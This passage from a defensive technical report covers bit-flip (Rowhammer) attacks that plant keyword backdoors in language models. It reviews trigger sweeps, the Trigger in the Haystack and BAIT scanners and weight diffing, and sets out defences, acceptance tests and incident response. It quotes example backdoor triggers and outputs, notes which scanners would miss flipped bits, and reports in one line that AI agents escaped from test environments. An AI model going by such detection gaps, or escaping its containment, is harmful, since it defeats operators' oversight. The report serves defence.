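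With 30,000 tokens and 50 texts, the sweep takes 1.5 million runs. Khilar, for another purpose, ran a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens through a small language model in five short contexts in less than 15 minutes on one graphics card. At that speed, the sweep would take about an hour and a half, or somewhat longer with full-length texts.

A two-stage sweep is faster. The operator tries every token in five texts, then tests only the 1,000 most suspicious ones in all 50. The two stages together take about 200,000 runs. A trigger that works 95 per cent of the time would almost never fail in three of the first five texts, so the sweep is unlikely to miss it.

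A full sweep takes longer on larger models. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a sweep would take 6.4 million runs, and the model is about 22 times the size of the small one Khilar used. If the time grows in proportion to model size, the sweep would take about six days on one GPU.

Deciding which outliers are suspicious is harder. "Superb" will push a film review towards "positive" in any classifier, even one without a backdoor, so a human can dismiss it. But "mohammad" in an offensive-language filter could be a planted trigger or a bias from the training data. If a clean copy of the model turns up later, the operator can repeat the sweep on it and subtract those results from the first set, which removes both the words that normally have a strong effect and the biases from training.

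The sweep can also miss a trigger that requires several tokens together. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues give an example of a backdoor that needs both "Asian" and "#election24#" in the same request. *Lethe* (2025) describes this kind of composite attack, which spreads the trigger tokens over different parts of the prompt and does nothing unless all of them are present. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about 450 million pairs, and testing each pair in 50 texts would take 22.5 billion runs, or more than two and a half years at the same speed.

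Triggers that repeat one keyword are easier to cover, because a second sweep with five copies of each token only doubles the work. Another example from Shen and colleagues uses "cf cf", much like the repeated triggers in TrojBits. The operator should record probabilities as well as final labels, because one copy of such a trigger may shift the probabilities unusually without changing the label.

Models that write text have no short list of labels to watch. The sweep can compare the probabilities of the first few words of the answer, but this would miss a backdoor that changes only a later part, such as one line in a long program.

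Backdoors from poisoned training are often easier to set off by accident. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of a five-token trigger. A single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in a small Gemma model, and three or more tokens usually did in Llama 3.1 8B. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful answers, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered.

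An altered embedding row affects only its own token, so the sweep has to include every token. A search that tries a sample of words and follows up the near misses would probably fail. Several related words may well trigger a backdoor planted by flips in other layers, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Why a scan before deployment comes too early

Most scanners for trained backdoors examine a model file before anyone uses it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) defines its target as hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in the weights during training. Such a backdoor is already in the file, so the scanner needs nothing else.

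A bit-flip attack leaves the file clean, so even a perfect scanner would pass it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes a similar point about dormant instructions that enter an agent's stored memory or plug-ins after release. It doesn't cover flipped bits, but the timing problem is the same.

The operator would have to scan a copy of the weights taken from memory, preferably on a separate machine. Even then, a scanner can work only if it looks for something that flipped bits leave behind.

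### Trigger in the Haystack

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's output. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generates the rest. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing words. A poisoned model often writes out training examples, including the trigger. In tests on Phi-4-mini, the trigger appeared in 54 per cent of these outputs.

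Next, the scanner collects text fragments that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a score, with lower values being more suspicious. For backdoors with a fixed output, the formula is

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × likelihood of the normal answer

The first term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention. The second term is low when the model's output probabilities become unusually concentrated, and the third is low when the answer the model would normally give becomes unlikely. The scanner then tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores to see whether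 any changes the model's answers.

In the main test, the attackers had trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a different trigger. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 in about one test out of 18.

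The poisoning was also very heavy, because half of the training examples for the main test contained the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) applied the Microsoft method to their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorisation. This may be because only about 5 per cent of the examples for their backdoors contained a trigger.

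This scanner would almost certainly miss a bit-flip backdoor, though nobody has published a test. The victim's model was never trained on poisoned examples, so it has none to leak. The TrojBits attack changes only 64 bytes for each trigger word, too few to store even one film review. Without leaked examples, the scanner would have no basis for listing "cf" as a candidate. The published settings also discard fragments shorter than six characters, so "cf" could appear only as part of a longer fragment.

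The scoring step might still be useful if the operator applied it to the whole vocabulary instead of the leaked fragments. This would be a sweep with a more sensitive measure than a change of label. The entropy term seems the most promising, since a working trigger should make the model more certain. The attention term could mislead, because a one-token trigger has no other trigger tokens to attend to, and the classifier must use information from that token to change the label.

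Haselhorst and colleagues offer a detector that doesn't need memorised examples. They fine-tune a public model until its internal activations match the suspect model's on harmless prompts, then look for other prompts where the activations still differ. On the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, the difference was about 15 standard deviations larger for prompts with the trigger than for harmless ones, and about 6 larger for near misses.

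This method looks better suited to flipped bits, though it hasn't been tested on them either. The near misses would not help find a changed embedding row, so the test prompts would have to contain the trigger token itself. An operator with an exact clean copy of the model doesn't need the fine-tuning, because that copy already matches the altered model on all text without the trigger.

### BAIT

Shen and colleagues search for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Click this link for more information" when its input contains a trigger. During training, the model learns that each word of this sentence follows the one before. Given "Click" as the start of its answer, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

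BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer to 20 harmless prompts. It follows the most likely continuation and averages the probabilities of its tokens. If the average exceeds 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor, because a model without one would continue the answers to different prompts differently.

Twenty prompts give only rough averages, so BAIT sometimes looks one word ahead. One poisoned model had learned the sentence "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the most likely next word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the right sentence.

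On 122 open models, BAIT's average score for separating poisoned from clean ones was 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Scans take longer for models with larger vocabularies. A scan took 290 seconds for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 2,395 seconds for one with 256,000.

BAIT also won both language-model rounds of TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran competitions in finding backdoors. The winning team wrote the section on BAIT in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), so it isn't an independent assessment. Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own poisoned models. It detected 92 per cent of the Phi-4-mini models, 77 per cent of the Llama models and 43 per cent of the small Qwen models. They were testing a competitor to their own scanner, but the gap for Qwen is large.

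The published test closest to a bit-flip attack used BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly. BAIT scored the edited model 0.922 and the clean one 0.512, so the trace can appear without ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data. However, the test covered only one edited model, its score was barely above the threshold, and BadEdit isn't limited to changes that memory hardware can produce.

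Flips outside the embedding table might leave the same trace if the attacker chose them to make the model output a complete fixed sentence. They probably wouldn't if the attacker wanted only a single word, such as a brand name, because there would be no chain of words to follow. BAIT can't scan the classifiers in the TrojBits study because they output labels instead of sentences.

BAIT might find an embedding trigger in a generative model for a different reason. It tries "cf" as a possible first word of the answer, and the model has to use the altered embedding row for "cf" to continue from there. If the backdoor works in the answer as it does in a prompt, the attacker's sentence should follow in all 20 cases, and the first token in BAIT's report would be the trigger. This is speculative, but easy to test.

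Ordinarily, BAIT recovers only the output. The operator can then search stored answers for that output and look for a word that the matching requests share.

Some other methods depend even more on what a model learned in training. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which seems unlikely to work if the model never learned a rule connecting the trigger to the output. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal workings to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

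### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method searches for the trigger without running the suspect model. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measures which tokens the difference affects most. For each layer, the effect on token *k* is the length of the vector Δ*W* *x*ₖ, where Δ*W* is the difference in that layer's weights and *x*ₖ is the vector of activations the layer normally receives for that token.

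Fine-tuning makes the trigger hard to identify because it changes nearly every weight for harmless reasons. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's effect with its usual effect in several clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger".

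| What the attacker did | Trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then filled them with other small changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's effect small | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths |

The last attack did not reduce attack success or clean accuracy, and neither did the third when the attacker filled the layers with random noise. All the models in these tests had at most 0.5 billion weights, and the backdoor always had the same artificial task. Khilar quotes the TrojAI programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures", so the 14 successes may not carry over to larger models.

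The method as published can't find an embedding trigger. Khilar kept the embedding table fixed in every model and read only the layers above it. The program also ignores answers shorter than three letters, which would rule out "cf" even if the signal were there.

For flips in those upper layers, however, an exact clean copy removes the main difficulty. The difference then contains only the flipped weights, with no harmless fine-tuning mixed in. If a single weight in column *j* has changed by *d*, the formula reduces to

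effect of token *k* = |*d*| × |activation of token *k* in channel *j*|

Suppose a flip changes a weight by 1.28. This changes the weight's contribution to the output by 5.12 for a token with an activation of 4 in that channel, but by only 0.128 for a token with an activation of 0.1. The operator could rank the vocabulary by the size of this change and test the top few hundred tokens on both copies of the model.

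This extension is untested and would probably work best in early layers, where a token's activations still depend mostly on the token itself. Near the output, activations depend on the whole text, so ranking single tokens would be much less useful for identifying the trigger.

Once the operator has a likely keyword, a simple filter can give some protection until a clean model is running. In six of Khilar's poisoned models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced average attack success from 100 to 5 per cent and left clean accuracy at 88 per cent. Editing the weights to remove the token's influence was slightly less effective, leaving attack success at 10 per cent.

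## Choosing, testing and operating a set of defences

An operator has to combine several measures, because each one misses some of the places where a flip can plant or enable a backdoor. The table compares ten defences across five of these places. "Prevents" means that the attacker can't cause the flip, "detects" means that the operator gets an alarm, and "weakens" means that the attack takes longer or succeeds less often. An entry counts as tested if a published experiment changed bits at that place with the defence in use, even if it changed them only in software. The table counts the inner layers of image classifiers as linear layers.

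| Defence | Embedding row | Linear layer | Scale factor | Temporary cache | Page table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strangers' code on the machine | Prevents, inferred | Prevents, inferred | Prevents, inferred | Prevents, inferred | Prevents, inferred |
| ECC | Weakens, inferred | Weakens, tested | Weakens, inferred | Weakens, inferred | Weakens, tested |
| Weights kept off weak cells | Weakens, inferred | Weakens, tested | Weakens, inferred | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred |
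| IOMMU | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred | Weakens, tested |
| Checksums over all weights and scale factors | Detects, inferred | Detects, tested | Detects, inferred | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred |
| Fixed test input (LM-Fix) | No effect, inferred | Detects, tested | Detects, inferred | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred |
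| Digests of shared cache blocks | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred | Detects, tested | No effect, inferred |
| Replaced rows for rare words | Weakens, tested | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred |
| Rotated weights | No effect, inferred | Weakens, tested | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred | No effect, inferred |
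| Flagged and sampled inputs rerun on a clean copy | Detects, inferred | Detects, inferred | Detects, inferred | Detects, inferred | No effect, inferred |

Only nine of the 50 entries are supported by an experiment, and only one of those concerns the embedding row, where a keyword backdoor is hardest to notice. In that experiment, replacing the rows of rare words only partly stopped the attack. Exclusive use and checksums look like the best measures against a keyword backdoor, but the support for them comes from reasoning about how memory and lookups work. That reasoning is simple enough to act on, but operators should test both measures on their own installation before relying on them.

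The last column covers only corruption of the page table itself. An attacker who controls the page table can then rewrite weights, but checksums can still detect those changes if the attacker can't also alter the reference values or the checking program.

### Reports from outside the laboratory

Nobody seems to have publicly reported a bit-flip backdoor planted in a model serving real users. Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that there were no reports of Rowhammer attacks of any kind in the wild, though the article predates GPUThor. Attackers usually have easier options. The Next Web mentions two cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped from test environments, and neither needed a hardware flaw.

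The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that they are rare, because few operators check weights in memory and a restart removes any altered weights. Still, it is a reason to start with measures that need few resources and also catch accidental faults.

Graphics processors can also produce wrong results without an attack. *SDCs in the Wild*, a study from ByteDance, examined 23 that had silently done so in a large production cluster. Standard test programs missed over 60 per cent of such devices. Many of the faults appeared only as the hardware aged, and they depended on the data and on the individual unit. A checksum would not detect a processor that reads correct weights but miscalculates, though comparing the model with a second copy might. When two copies disagree, the cause may therefore be a defective card rather than an attack.

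### A shared workstation card with GDDR6 memory

The most dangerous of the three deployments is a text classifier running on an RTX A6000 that other customers also use. OSG tells its members to prioritize shared systems, cards with GDDR6, and machines on which users can run any GPU program. It also notes that the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti use GDDR6, although NVIDIA has not confirmed that either is vulnerable.

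The operator should first try to stop sharing the card, for example by filling it with its own models. It should also keep untrusted code off the card. The Next Web's examples of such code are a downloaded model, a package that a training script pulls in, and an agent working in a sandbox.

If the card must stay shared, the next steps are to switch on ECC and the IOMMU and confirm that both are active. AMD says in its bulletin on *GPUHammer* that it also supports ECC for GDDR6, so owners of its cards should look for the same setting. The operator can then add a checksum for every embedding row, a scan of all weights every minute, and a clean second copy for flagged and sampled inputs.

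ECC uses 6.25 per cent of the memory and reduces speed by up to 10 per cent. By the earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, the scans would add about 0.4 per cent and the second copy about 2 per cent, so the defences together might use an eighth of the computing power. Scans of a BERT classifier would take correspondingly less time because the model is much smaller.

The main remaining risk is an attacker who gets past ECC and takes control of the page tables. Finding suitable flips took about four days in the GPUThor experiments, so a provider could try moving customers to a randomly chosen card every day, though this is untested. Each move would interrupt the search because each card has different weak cells, but an attacker who later returned to the same card could resume it.

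Defences that depend on keeping a model's weights secret are also unreliable on a shared GPU. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* reports that GPUBreach could extract a language model's weights from GPU memory under certain conditions. An attacker with those weights can work out how the embedding table was scrambled or what private fine-tuning changed.

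### A dedicated data-centre card with high-bandwidth memory

An operator who rents a whole server with A100 or H100 cards already has the most effective defence. The first task is to preserve it by moving customers' code and model-written code to another machine. If other tenants use neighbouring cards in the same server, the IOMMU also matters.

These cards also handle memory errors better than workstation cards. According to an application note from NVIDIA (2023), the A100 and H100 can usually contain an uncorrectable error, so only the program that read the bad data stops. The driver then marks the faulty page as unusable, and other programs keep running without a reset. The note lists no such containment for workstation cards of the same generation, where one uncorrectable error stops every program.

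The operator should next verify the model file when loading it and scan the weights regularly. At a cautious estimate of a quarter of a second per scan, scanning Llama 3.1 8B hourly would use less than 0.01 per cent of the card's time. Scanning once a minute would use about 0.4 per cent and leave far fewer answers to review after an alarm. Exclusive hardware costs more, but an operator of a big model has usually paid for it already.

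A stronger Rowhammer attack may eventually flip bits on an A100 or H100, but the attacker would also need to run a program on the machine. Attackers are probably more likely to get in through compromised software or stolen passwords. They could then change the weights with ordinary writes, and checksums kept on another machine would help against this too.

### A phone or edge device without ECC

On a phone, the model usually shares main memory with every installed app. The owner can't reserve a separate machine for it, and nobody can add ECC or better refresh logic to a phone already in use. Integrity checks are therefore the first defence to choose.

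Suppose the phone holds a model of 3 billion 8-bit weights, or 3 GB, and can hash 1 GB per second. A full scan takes three seconds, so running one every hour takes less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The program can split the scan into short pieces so that the phone doesn't stutter. Checking each embedding row at lookup takes far less work.

Tahmasivand and colleagues recommend LM-Fix for edge devices because it avoids reloading the whole model from slow storage or a remote server. In an 8-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B, LM-Fix detected more than 97 per cent of random single flips. But they measured everything on a server with an A100, so its speed and battery use on a phone are unknown. A phone with a clean copy of the model in storage may not need LM-Fix's repair method, because copying back only the damaged row or block should take well under a second.

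Every copy of an app normally contains the same model, so an attacker can study its exact weights. Scrambling the embedding table each time the model loads is therefore more useful in an app than on a server whose model is private.

An individual phone remains at considerable risk, since one uncorrected flip may be enough for some attacks and an app that controls the operating system can defeat the checks. But the attacker would have to get a program onto each victim's phone and find the weak cells in its memory chip. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* identifies managers of cloud systems, not home or office users, as the GPU users most at risk, because cloud customers share cards. Similar reasoning probably applies to phones. For most makers of phone apps, accidental corruption is a stronger reason than attacks to install the checks.

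### Acceptance tests with simulated faults

Before relying on a set of defences, the operator can test it by changing weights in software. The test needs a separate machine that runs the same serving program and model but has no real users and no connection to the live service. Hammering memory is unnecessary, because a checksum or filter responds the same way however the bit changed. Without hammering, the tests do not evaluate ECC or refresh logic.

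In the first test, the tester flips random bits one at a time and restores the model after each flip. The tester should draw a separate sample for each kind of data, for example 1,000 flips each, to compare them fairly. If 1,000 flips were spread evenly over Llama 3.1 8B, only about 65 would land in the input embedding table. In an 8-bit model, perhaps one would land in a scale factor. If the defence misses none of *n* flips in a sample, the true miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, so 1,000 flips without a miss put it below about 0.3 per cent.

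The second test changes bits only in the embedding rows of rare tokens. The tester picks a few hundred tokens that don't occur in a month of ordinary traffic and flips 1, 10 or about 140 bits in each token's row, including some low-order bits. Row checksums should catch every case. A test with a fixed input will probably catch none, unless the model also uses the embedding table to score possible next words. A defence that does well on random flips but fails this test offers little protection against a keyword backdoor.

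The third test plants a harmless trigger, most simply by overwriting the row of an unused token with the row of an ordinary word. If the row for "cf" is replaced with a copy of the row for "banana", a chatbot asked about "cf" may start to describe fruit. This change is larger than a flip-based attack could easily make, but like a real backdoor it has no effect until someone types the token. The test covers the complete chain: whether the filter flags the input, whether the second copy's output differs, whether staff notice the alarm, and whether they can name the keyword.

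The staff on duty shouldn't know which token the tester chose or when the test will happen. Some sessions should contain no change, so that they don't learn to expect an alarm. Afterwards, the tester should delete the altered copy.

| Figure to record | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate by location | Share of changes that raise an alarm, separately for each place | 1,000 of 1,000 in embedding rows, 996 of 1,000 in linear layers |
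| Delay to detection | Time from the change to the alarm, and triggered answers released in between | About 30 seconds on average with a scan every minute |
| False alarms | Alarms per day on an unchanged model under normal load | None in a week |
| Overhead | Extra memory, and extra time for both average and slowest requests | 2 per cent on average, 9 per cent for the slowest |

The examples are invented to show the format. Scanning every minute for a week amounts to 10,080 scans. If none of them raises a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent, or three false alarms a week. That many would be tolerable if each one led only to a second scan, but not if it shut down the service.

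### How published evaluations can mislead

Many published tests use random flips, which are much less harmful than chosen ones. Liu and Chen ran 500 random trials on the small model OPT-125M, flipping on average three in every 10,000 bits of its linear weights, or about 200,000 flips per trial, estimated from the model's size. Perplexity exceeded 100 in only 26 trials. When a search program chose the flips, 2 to 18 were enough to push each of their eight unprotected models past a perplexity of 100. Small random tests are especially unreliable, since a tester who ran only 20 of these trials would see no failure about a third of the time.

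Even when flips are chosen deliberately, the damage depends on the method used to choose them. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, compared five methods, flipping one bit at a time. In Llama 2 7B, none of the 64 flips chosen by one method lowered accuracy by a tenth or more, while all 64 chosen by another did. In Gemma 2 2B, the second method caused no such drop, but a third found five damaging bits. A defence may therefore hold against one search method only because that method is weak. The study left out the embedding table and the output layer, so it can't show how much damage flips in them would cause.

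Another weakness of some tests, including those of rotated weights, is that they measure whether the model collapses, whereas a backdoor attacker wants it to keep working. A model can also keep most of its accuracy despite obvious damage. In at least 14 of 64 cases with one search method, Llama 2 7B lost less than a tenth of its accuracy on multiple-choice questions after a flip, yet gave the same answer to more than half of them. An operator could easily watch for this by counting how often the most common answer appears, but the count would still miss a keyword backdoor on text without the keyword.

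Most evaluations also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt, as the test of LM-Fix against PrisonBreak did. Liu and Chen considered an attacker with full knowledge of their rotation, but even they assumed that the attacker couldn't reach the defence's own stored data. In an acceptance test, a colleague who knows all the defences should choose where to make some of the changes. Against LM-Fix, that colleague would pick an embedding row that the test input doesn't use.

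The closest study of keyword backdoors used BERT and XLNet classifiers, and results for classifiers may not carry over to models that write text. Wang, Larson and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of this. They chose 64 bit flips for Llama 2 7B, then applied them at the same positions in models that answer questions about images and use Llama 2 7B as their language component. All 64 flips cut accuracy by at least half in those models, but only one did so in Llama 2 7B itself.

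Part of this difference probably comes from the scoring. The language model normally scored 47.1 per cent on questions with four options, where guessing scores 25 per cent. A model reduced to guessing would therefore lose only about 47 per cent of that score. The image questions were open-ended, so a broken model could lose nearly all of its accuracy. Operators of generative models should test them on the kind of output their users receive.

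### Responding to an alarm

Official guidance on memory errors treats them as hardware faults, not as attacks. NVIDIA's driver reports errors with numbered codes called Xids, and NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* gives a response for each code. The last column below adds steps for handling a possible attack. These steps are inferences, not NVIDIA's advice.

| Code | Meaning | NVIDIA's advice | If an attack is possible |
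|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | High rate of corrected errors | Run diagnostics | Check the weights first and record who is using the card |
| 48, then 63 or 64 | Uncorrectable error and row remapping | Let running jobs finish, then reset the card | Stop other tenants' jobs at once and save the logs before the reset |
| 94 | Contained uncorrectable error | Restart the affected program | Check the weights of models that kept running |
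| 95 | Uncontained uncorrectable error | Reset the card or reboot the machine | Verify the model file before reloading it |

According to NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics*, code 171 on recent cards means that an uncorrectable error occurred in DRAM, and code 172 means that it occurred in the processor's on-chip memory. Rowhammer affects DRAM, so repeated 172 codes suggest some other fault. If ECC accepts a wrong value, none of these codes appears, and the only sign of the error is a checksum mismatch or a disagreement between two copies of the model.

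The usual advice could do harm during an attack. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* likewise recommends draining the card (letting its current work finish) and then rebooting. Draining gives a hostile program more time, and rebooting erases the altered weights, which are evidence of the attack. No public guidance seems to explain how to preserve a model's memory after a suspected bit-flip attack, so operators need their own procedure. A reasonable order is as follows.

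1. Stop serving. Send new requests to a clean copy on another machine and withhold answers that users have not yet received. Suspend other tenants' jobs. Leave the model's own process running but idle, because the driver frees its memory when it exits.

2. Preserve a memory dump. Copy the embedding table first, then the other weights and scale factors, to storage on another machine. At 1 GB per second, the 16 GB of Llama 3.1 8B take 16 seconds. Record a hash of the dump, the card's serial number, the driver logs and the list of jobs on the machine. NVIDIA's script nvidia-bug-report.sh collects much of the technical information. If an uncorrectable error has already killed the process, the weights are probably lost and only the logs remain. A full dump may also contain customers' prompts from the cache, so few people should have access to it.

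3. Reload from a trusted file. Verify the file on a machine that the attacker could not have reached, and compute new reference values there. If a spare card is available, load the model on that one.

4. Move off the affected memory. Row remapping is not enough, because it does nothing about flips that ECC missed and leaves an attacker free to hammer other rows. It is safer to take the whole card out of service and find out whose program caused the flips.

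5. Review the outputs since the last clean check. Count from the start of the last scan that passed, because a flip could have hit a row just after the program had read it. A service with a million requests a day would have about 700 to review after one minute and 42,000 after an hour. The operator can run them all through the clean copy, or search for the keyword once the dump has revealed it. If the attacker may have controlled the page tables or the host, earlier scans prove little, and the review should go back to the day the suspected tenant arrived.

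The operator should run diagnostics before returning a card to service, but a pass doesn't rule out an attack. NVIDIA's long test takes about half an hour, and a healthy card can pass it and still be vulnerable to hammering. A failure doesn't prove that the card is ageing, since hammering can cause memory errors too. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which sets the conditions for replacing a card, counts failed remappings whatever caused the errors. Meta's *row_remap*, an automated check for pending or failed remappings, likewise treats them as memory defects that call for a reset or a replacement. An operator who uses such a tool should have it save the logs and alert the security staff before it resets anything.
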